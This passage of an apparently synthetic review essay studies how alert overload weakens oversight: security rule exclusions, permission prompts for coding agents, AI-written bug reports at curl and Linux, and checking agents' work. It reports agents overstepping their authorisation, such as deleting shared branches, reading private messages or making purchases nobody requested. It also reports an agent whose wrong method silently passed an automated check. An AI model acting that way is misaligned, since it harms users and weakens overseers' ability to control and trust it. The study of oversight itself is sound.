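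The proposed explanation is that an alert normally prompts someone to review the rule that raised it. An analyst investigates, decides whether the alert was useful, and may suggest a change. An exclusion stops alerts for one kind of activity, so nothing prompts anyone to review the decision to exclude it. The rule still works for everything else, so it appears to be working properly. If the excluded activity later becomes dangerous, the staff see no alert and have no reason to look.

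Adding an exclusion is much easier than removing one. The person who adds it knows what caused the noise and benefits at once from a shorter queue, while anyone removing it later has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and may bring the noise back. In one rule, a maintainer excluded a broad category of software and left a note asking users to replace this with exclusions for the specific programs they ran, but the broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

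A temporary overload can therefore cause a permanent loss of coverage, because an exclusion added on a busy day still applies when the queue is empty. Organisations that copy the public rules also copy the exclusions, even if they never had the software that caused the noise. Hospitals face a similar risk when staff switch off alarms, as the manager in Beijing warned.

Maintainers were not noticeably more careful with a rule that was the only one for a particular attack method. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89 per cent) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86 per cent) on rules that overlapped with others. The first group is too small to rule out a modest difference.

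An exclusion should stay if the harmless program it covers still runs, so one that lasts is not necessarily a mistake. The study had no data on the networks where the rules operate, so it shows that the rules detect less than they used to, but not that anyone missed an attack as a result. The counts are also approximate. The only person who checked the software's results, one of the study's authors, agreed with 83 per cent of the new exclusions it flagged. The software also recorded some spelling changes as withdrawals and missed cases where one broad exclusion replaced several narrow ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

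The study suggests giving each exclusion a review date, so that someone has to decide to keep it. It also suggests warning maintainers when they are about to narrow the only rule for an attack method. Both steps would take some of the time that exclusions save.

### Filtering, ranking and grouping with AI

AI screening works on alerts that the detection rules have already raised and does not change the rules. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of such systems, most published since 2015.

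A filter records features of each alert, such as its type, source and time and the importance of the machine, and learns which combinations analysts usually dismissed in the past. It then hides new alerts that look similar. Because a missed attack can do far more harm than an unnecessary check, designers of working systems typically require the filter to hide less than 2 per cent of malicious alerts.

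This method can copy the errors of tired staff. If overworked analysts wrongly dismissed one kind of alert, the filter learns to hide it, and analysts can't correct the mistake because they no longer see those alerts. As with exclusions, the team would have to check a sample of the hidden alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found no established, auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into detection rules without the system gradually suppressing too much.

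Ranking systems keep every alert but put the most worrying ones first. They combine each alert's severity with information such as how critical the machine is and whether its user has been behaving unusually. Ranking is safer than filtering only if analysts eventually reach the end of the queue, because an alert they never reach has the same effect as a hidden one.

Grouping alerts reduces the number of decisions analysts must make without discarding evidence. An intrusion might begin with a deceptive email, continue with a stolen password and end with a large transfer of files, and each step may look minor by itself. Grouping software links the alerts by time, user and machine and presents them as one incident. A system called DeepCASE groups events that occur in similar circumstances so that analysts can judge each group once. In an evaluation on real company data, it cut analysts' workload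 by about 90 per cent and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001 per cent of cases.

Few of these systems have been tested under realistic conditions. Only nine of the 87 studies used real SOC alerts or a working deployment, and one of those nine, Yang and colleagues' study of alerts at the supercomputing centre, tested no remedy. Four of the others share authors with the survey. Of the remaining 78 studies, 65 used public test data and 13 relied on simulations or other limited evidence.

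Public test data often differ from what analysts see. About two thirds of the filtering studies used two datasets that contain records of network traffic, not alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that includes analysts' decisions, the time each decision took, and enough history to test ranking properly. Some researchers also train a system on data from after the test period, which makes it look better than it would be in use. A filter may learn facts that hold at just one company, such as which machine is a harmless scanner, but only one of the 87 studies documented performance in more than one environment.

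Large language models can help analysts with the alerts that reach them, for example by explaining a command or summarising an incident. In Microsoft's 2023 randomised trial of its own Security Copilot, 149 novices worked about 26 per cent faster with the assistant and were 7 per cent more accurate. With the same gain in speed, the single reviewer in the earlier queueing example would handle 7.6 alerts an hour instead of six. If 5.4 alerts arrived each hour, the average time to finish one would fall from 100 minutes to about 28. But the trial's participants knew whether they had the assistant, and experienced analysts might gain less.

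The time saved also depends on how much checking the AI's answers need. Ndichu and colleagues propose comparing how long a manual investigation takes with the total time for an assisted one, including waiting for the answer, verifying it, switching between tools and finishing the work. An assistant that answers in seconds can still slow an analyst down if its mistakes are hard to spot.

The survey's main field evidence on language models is a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues followed 45 analysts at one SOC for ten months. The analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, about seven per person per month, most often for help understanding or writing commands. At that rate, the model can have taken over only a small part of their work. The study did not measure whether investigations became quicker or analysts missed fewer attacks.

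## People approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software by editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Before an action that could do harm, it may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse. A permission prompt resembles an alert, but it appears because of the type of action, not because of any sign of danger. Most prompts therefore concern harmless actions, even when the software works as designed.

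### Why one task produces so many prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent, in its original default mode, asks the user before running a command or changing a file. It can read and search files without asking. The user can allow an action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that type.

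Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four instructions, each of which led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do it, so they ask users to judge details that they have otherwise left to the agent.

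Checking a command properly takes effort. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to ask which files, accounts or machines a command affects, whether it relies on a broad pattern, whether they can undo it, whether it could reveal a password, and whether a read-only command would do instead. At 30 seconds each, checking 100 commands this way would take 50 minutes. The approval prompt may not contain the answers to these questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

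A single agent waits for an answer before it continues, so its prompts do not pile up in a queue as security alerts do, but checking them makes the task take longer. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One said that prompts defeated the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users can therefore be short of time for prompts even when only one is on the screen.

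### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on permission prompts so far. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

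Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
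| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier in this experiment because they rarely noticed what it missed.

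The 89 per cent applies to commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. The August article does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

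### Fatigue explains few of the misses

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

Declining attention would produce such a fall because answering prompts is repetitive. Learned approval would also produce one, through a form of the cry-wolf effect in which each harmless prompt makes the next seem less worth reading. Giving some testers a break would help distinguish these explanations, since attention should recover while a learned habit should persist, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Congestion explains the fall less well because the prompts came one at a time, though testers may have hurried to finish.

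None of these processes, which operate within a session, explains why testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. The decline during the session accounts for only about 4 per cent of the 910 misses. The true share could be larger, because "early" may include testers who had already answered several prompts. Even so, these results look very different from those of Turan's simulated reviewer, who starts perfect and never falls below 20 per cent.

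The testers may have learned to approve prompts before the study began. They may also not have understood the commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post on the announcement, calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests websites for a living might not recognise a command that would alarm a programmer.

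They also had little to lose, because the files were not theirs and they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them destroy anything important in a test environment. People working on their own projects might take more care, but even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve about three in five of the dangerous commands.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the number of prompts that came before the dangerous one. If it did not, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely than careful ones to reach 50 prompts. The refusal rate could then fall with the number of prompts even if no individual became less careful. Anthropic also does not say how many testers were in the early and late groups.

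Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It also reported that, among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on which sessions the system flagged. Willison accepted that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resistance to attacks.

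### Why users approve prompts but reject plans

People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to Anthropic. This does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous. But the 3 per cent of prompts that ordinary users refuse is close to the 5 per cent of dangerous commands that testers refused late in a session. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but it suggests that by that point testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a routine one.

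Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any command, and that another 43 per cent had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

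Automatic approval rules resemble the exclusions that security teams add to noisy detection rules. A user who is tired of approving harmless Python programs can write a one-line rule that also lets the agent run a harmful program without asking. The rule still applies when the user is no longer busy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. Because all the reports concerned damage, they do not show how often automatic approval is safe.

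Experienced users may supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the work that follows one instruction) that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this increase as a sign of active monitoring, but users commonly interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, and an interruption may come too late to prevent harm such as the deletion of files.

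Users reject 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. One likely reason is that users know what they want and can compare a plan with it, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and sometimes a search through other files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, similarly found that 65 per cent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command.

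This supports asking people to make fewer, larger decisions, but a high rejection rate does not show that they make those decisions well. Plans may contain more to disagree with, and people may routinely reject them to ask for changes. People who request a plan also probably intend to read it. A fair comparison would insert faulty plans into real sessions, as Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, and count how many people noticed them.

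A person can also approve a plan that leaves the dangerous detail undecided. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same software). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine, but to be useful for safety, it would have needed to state which branches the agent would delete and whether anyone could restore them.

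*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Involving people helped to correct poor plans and errors in carrying them out, but in some tasks it made the plans worse. Plausible plans also led people to trust the agent when it was wrong, and people found it mentally demanding to take part in planning and execution. Someone who had to review dozens of plans a day might therefore soon approve them with little scrutiny, as happens with permission prompts.

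The timing of a review matters too. According to Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result. An early error can spoil every later step, and a few well-placed checks could catch it without asking the user to approve every command.

### What independent experiments add

Two studies from outside the AI companies help explain why people approve unsafe actions even when they are not overloaded. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name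 looks normal, so the approval prompt alone gives no reason to refuse.

Twenty volunteers used each of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
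| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A lack of information explains much of the 55 per cent. The volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half the actions were unsafe, so the cause cannot be too many prompts or a long run of harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

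The most informative prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short ones. At the median times, 100 of them would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 short ones. A user who had to answer them all day might go back to clicking without reading. More informative prompts are therefore most likely to help if users also receive fewer prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of fewer prompts. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions and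 sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

Participants with ten prompts blocked 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, and those with 18 blocked 60 per cent. Congestion and the cry-wolf effect both predict the opposite, since the group with ten prompts had less to review and 70 per cent of its prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with 39 per cent for the other group. The group with ten prompts also spent more time on each one, about 12 seconds instead of eight, although some of the extra time may reflect harder decisions.

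The result may not hold for hundreds of prompts, because reviewing 18 took less than two and a half minutes and probably tired nobody. Participants may also have approved some actions deliberately. Of those who reviewed all 18, 88 per cent let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome. The actions were milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the refusal rates are not directly comparable.

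A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. The rules cut the prompts to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Most of the others went ahead because participants approved them when asked, and Yan could not establish why they did. A rule reduces the burden of review only if it decides cases in advance, and people were reluctant to decide before they had seen a particular case.

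### What developers report about their own attention

In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 33.6 per cent of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests, which seems to be learned approval. A shortage of time may also have played a part, since the same person said there was no way to go through all the requests. Another interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work.

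In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they checked requests more carefully when these involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. People who do this should catch far more than the 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught in a test environment. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or they are more careful with their own files than the testers were in the test environment. An experiment in people's own projects could show which is true, provided that the dangerous command could not run.

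Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were also not clearly more careful when approving agents' actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can inspect code later, whereas an approval prompt interrupts their work and requires a decision about an action that has not happened yet.

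Neither survey can show that more prompts cause careless approval. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. Anthropic's late-session result supports this hypothesis, but confirming it would require randomly assigning the number of earlier prompts.

### The reviews that Anthropic still leaves to people

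Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that an organisation and its customers depend on. Unlike a tester who meets an unexpected command among dozens of routine ones, an engineer who sets aside half an hour to check a change to a live database expects a serious decision, knows the system and will suffer if it fails.

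No experiment has measured how well such reviews work, and people do not always review more carefully when the stakes are high. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The safety-critical developers may have had other safeguards or used agents more. An organisation that relies on these reviews would need to protect time for them and check whether reviewers notice planted errors.

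Automatic screening could make the decisions left to people more worthwhile. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who must approve every action sees 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one. With the error rates from Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier would flag about five actions in 1,000, and roughly one in six of those would be dangerous. A person could spend several minutes on each flagged action.

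When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user then has to answer permission prompts in a session where the classifier has already blocked several actions.

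## Shared review queues that receive AI-generated reports

When many senders share a small group of reviewers, each report can delay everyone else's, whereas a permission prompt holds up only the agent that raised it. In open-source software projects, for example, anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to decide whether it is real. AI tools have made these reports much easier to write, but people still have to check them.

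### False reports at the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the effect of AI-written reports in a series of blog posts and emails. In mid-2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), the project's seven-person security team received about two reports a week. Each took up three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

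About 20 per cent of the reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for AI-written junk, and only about 5 per cent described a genuine vulnerability. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for every genuine vulnerability. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of reports had been genuine, which implies at most 10 to 80 hours for each one.

Stenberg worked on curl full-time, but his colleagues might have had only three hours a week for it. If that was true of all six colleagues, they had 18 hours a week between them. If Stenberg took part in every review, two reports would have taken between 2 and 18 of those hours. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, which would have taken his colleagues between 8 and 72 hours.

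The team first tried to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a form that asked senders whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banned senders could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

The project then ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. Stenberg (2026) suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, but something else also seems to have contributed. He published a comparison, using data from the reporting platform HackerOne, in which other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the same year.

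Stenberg noted in *curl security moves again* that reports fell sharply in February. But curl had also moved from HackerOne to another platform, and some senders may not have found it. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Reports soon arrived faster than in 2025, so money was not necessary to fill the queue.

### Better reports, and more of them

The new reports were much better. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as had arrived in two months two years earlier. Stenberg wrote in an email of 18 May 2026 that the team had assessed most of them by the following Monday.

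The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing. In an informal poll for the original post, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend.

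In most hospital and security data, a heavier load comes with a larger share of false alerts. At curl, however, the number of reports doubled while the share that were genuine roughly tripled. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports and said the project had never experienced such pressure. The team's work should have become easier if false reports had been the main burden.

Genuine reports can take more work than false ones. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, someone has to write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code, draft a public advisory and keep in touch with the sender. The team was getting twice as many reports, and the share that were genuine was three times as high, so it had about six times as many real flaws to deal with. By November 2026 it had confirmed 81 flaws that year, nearly as many as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years.

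Congestion explains the strain better than distrust does, because Stenberg considered the reports typically accurate, though much too long. Other work suffered first, as the maintainers neglected new features, parts of the code and documentation. A few days before a release in early September, they stopped assessing reports altogether so that they could prepare the release properly. Afterwards they returned to what Stenberg, in his email of 5 September 2026, called an "extensive queue".

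The most serious report came in the autumn and described only the third flaw since 2021 that the team rated high in severity. The team brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, and that release also fixed 21 less serious flaws. The team could evidently still pick out an urgent report, as the nurses filmed in Philadelphia did with alarms. But this account comes from one maintainer, Stenberg, who did not publish the hours spent on each report, and a real flaw that the team wrongly dismissed would not appear among the 81.

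### True reports of little value

In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the project received 45 reports at once. Stenberg passed them to the team over several days to soften the effect.

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
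| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

Of these 45 reports, 41 identified something that needed fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities, which is how the scanner had labelled all of them. Either 9 or 89 per cent of the reports were therefore false, depending on the definition. The false-alarm rate for the intensive care alarms that a physician judged from video also depends on how "false" is defined.

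The team confirmed 11 per cent of the reports, down from 15 or 16 per cent earlier, partly because it had raised its standard. It now classes a flaw as an ordinary bug if the flaw depends on a combination of options that nobody is likely to use. That is sensible when the queue is long, but it means the share of reports counted as genuine can fall even if their quality stays the same. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering leaving the programme if later findings were equally trivial.

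### Duplicates on the Linux kernel's private list

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a private mailing list for security reports. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said the list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier and about ten a week over the previous year, with AI slop accounting for all of the increase. In 2026 it was getting five to ten a day. Most of these reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

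Different people also began to report the same bug, which had never happened before and now happened daily. A duplicate can be accurate without giving the maintainers any new information, but someone still has to read it to recognize it as a duplicate. This may explain why TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* describes the list as flooded with useless reports even though Tarreau considered most of them correct.

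A private list makes duplicate reports more likely because senders can't see what others have reported. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, argued in May 2026 that bugs found by AI are practically never secret, and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes the project's rules, which require senders to treat such bugs as public and report them directly to the maintainers of the affected code. Reports must be short and include a tested way to reproduce the bug.

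The Linux kernel's *security bugs* guidance says that researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at about the same time, often on the same day. It asks senders not to publish how to reproduce a bug, since attackers could use that information. It also warns that ordinary bugs sent to the security list use up triage capacity that other reports need.

The rule applies only to people who say they used AI, so someone who wants private handling can avoid it by not mentioning AI. People who sent reports to curl soon stopped disclosing their AI use. curl instead divides reports by severity. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below that threshold.

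Stenberg accepts that handling reports publicly does not reduce the work each one takes. He hopes that more people will share the work, and that outsiders will spot incomplete fixes before a release. But attackers also learn of minor flaws earlier, while most users are still running the vulnerable version.

### What happened when curl stopped accepting reports

curl also tried closing the queue. As Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), the project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Reports sent by email would go unanswered too. Customers who paid for support kept their access to the team.

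At the previous rate of just over one a day, people would have sent about 35 reports in that time, about five of them genuine. The team expected many of these to arrive when it reopened. The first came within half an hour, but in an email of 8 August 2026 Stenberg counted only seven reports in the first week, which was the normal rate, and one of them was genuine.

It is unclear what happened to the July reports. Senders may have lost interest, turned to other projects or waited longer than a week. Other security teams that Stenberg belonged to saw no slowdown in July, so people had not generally stopped looking for flaws. If some senders gave up, real flaws may have gone unreported, although duplicates are frequent enough on the kernel list to suggest that someone else would often find them again. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

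The maintainers felt relief within days and called the break a success. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a team that had recovered its energy. The closure gave the maintainers rest and removed the queue at the same time, so it does not show whether tiredness or lack of time had been the problem. Giving each reviewer a week off in turn, while reports kept arriving, would have separated the two explanations.

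No new customers bought support to keep their access, and Stenberg (2026) concludes from this that companies using curl were not worried. The companies may also have assumed that someone else would deal with any emergency. A company that pays for reviewers' time also protects every other user of the software, so each company has a reason to let others pay.

### Queues that have to stay open

Organisations in Japan must report certain data breaches to the country's privacy regulator, which can't pause its intake for a month. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day. In spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day.

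Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but nothing indicates that AI wrote the reports. The load grew because there were more breaches to report, so better filtering of false reports would do little to reduce it. If the regulator had the same staff and gave every report equal time, each would get about an eighth as much time as before. The effect could be smaller if many reports came from one attack on a shared supplier, which staff could investigate once. The figures count only reports received, so they do not show how handling times changed.

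The queue for reports of suspected child abuse must also stay open. American law requires online platforms to send apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that makes it available to police. A platform can be fined for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much in good faith, so it has the same incentive to over-report as the banks in Takáts's model.

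Automated reporting can also move work from the sender to the reviewer. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched images to known child abuse material and reported them without any employee looking at them. A federal appeals court held that an investigator should have obtained a warrant before opening them. When a platform saves a few seconds by not viewing a file, the police may therefore have to spend far longer getting a warrant. Unlike curl, they cannot raise their standard for which reports matter without leaving some children in danger.

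### Who pays for a shorter queue

Every way of rationing reviewers' time puts the burden on someone, and most risk losing some true reports:

| Response | Who bears the cost | True reports most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| End rewards | Researchers who lose income | Those from skilled people who work for pay |
| Charge a fee, refunded if the report is valid | Senders, and staff who handle payments | Those from people unable or unwilling to pay first |
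| Require a good reputation | New senders | A newcomer's first discovery |
| Close the channel for a time | Users who remain exposed | Any that senders do not submit later |
| Handle minor flaws in public | Users, until they install the fix | Few, unless senders object to publicity |
| Require a tested way to reproduce the flaw | Senders | Flaws that are real but hard to trigger |
| Sort reports automatically | Users, if the software makes mistakes | Those that the software underrates |

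curl rejected a fee. Stenberg thought it hostile for an open project, and expected refunds and international payments to create more work. A contributor to the mailing list of curl (2025) suggested considering only reports from senders with a positive reputation on HackerOne, which would have saved investigation time even if the number of submissions hardly changed.

Both proposals suit the queue of 2025, when about 95 per cent of reports were not genuine vulnerabilities. They would do much less to reduce the queue of 2026, because a company whose AI tools find real flaws would get its fees back and soon earn an excellent reputation. By September, one such company, AISLE, had submitted most of the reports waiting at curl. Only a charge for the reviewers' time, like the toll in Naor's queue, would make these companies send fewer reports, and it would discourage them from reporting flaws that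 the project wants to fix.

Automatic sorting could recognise duplicates, but to save much more time it would also have to judge severity, which AI tools still do poorly. The team agreed with only five of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner classed as vulnerabilities. A sorting program that overrated reports this often would discard few real vulnerabilities but save the maintainers little work. The scanner also reported 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which would include any serious flaws it had underrated. The team had not yet examined these when Stenberg described the results.

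Senders can do more of the checking themselves. LWN describes how Daniel Diniz, a hobbyist, used Claude Code to look for bugs in 44 Python extensions containing nearly a million lines of code. He found more than 575 that he considered confirmed, with a false-positive rate of about 10 to 15 per cent after review, and reproduced about 140 of them from Python. He also worked with the maintainers on fixes, and 14 projects have accepted them. This work makes each report quicker to handle, but the maintainers still have to review every fix, and the method does not limit how many people do the same.

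## Whether the alarm findings apply to the oversight of AI

Someone who reviews AI decisions may read flags, approval requests, reports or long logs of what an agent did. The findings from hospitals, security centres and control rooms should apply best to reviewers who work under similar conditions.

| Condition | What happened in the human studies | Review of AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Few alerts are true | People caught fewer malicious emails when these were very rare | Similar, since most of what agents do is harmless |
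| Checking is slow and other work competes | Students ignored most of the least reliable alarms once they had a second extra task | Similar or worse where the evidence is a long log |
| Nobody learns of mistakes | No experiment varied feedback directly | Similar, since a wrong result can look right |
| Checking is quick | Students rarely ignored even very unreliable alarms | Depends on the task |
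| The reviewer has their own view of the situation | Air traffic controllers often acted before the alert appeared | Users know what they want, but seldom see how the agent does it |

### Slow checks and quick ones

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the range the laboratory's automatic check accepted. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

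A nurse who ignores a true alarm may discover the mistake when the patient gets worse. But if the researchers had accepted the fly result, they would have had no sign that it was wrong, and they might have trusted the agent more the next time.

Reading an agent's steps can take far longer than reading its answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it, so one reviewer could read about 16 such logs in a working day.

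Some checks in the same laboratory took only a glance. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. He could use this check because he knew how flies walk, much as a controller can judge an alert by looking at the two aircraft. But he said the plot would not reveal an error in frame numbering. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them will attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks plausible.

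Passi and Singh studied one laboratory, where the researchers reviewed the agents' work after each run and had no stream of alerts to keep up with. Their cases show how much effort a check can take, but not whether people check less well as the number of reviews rises.

### Competing duties on a submarine

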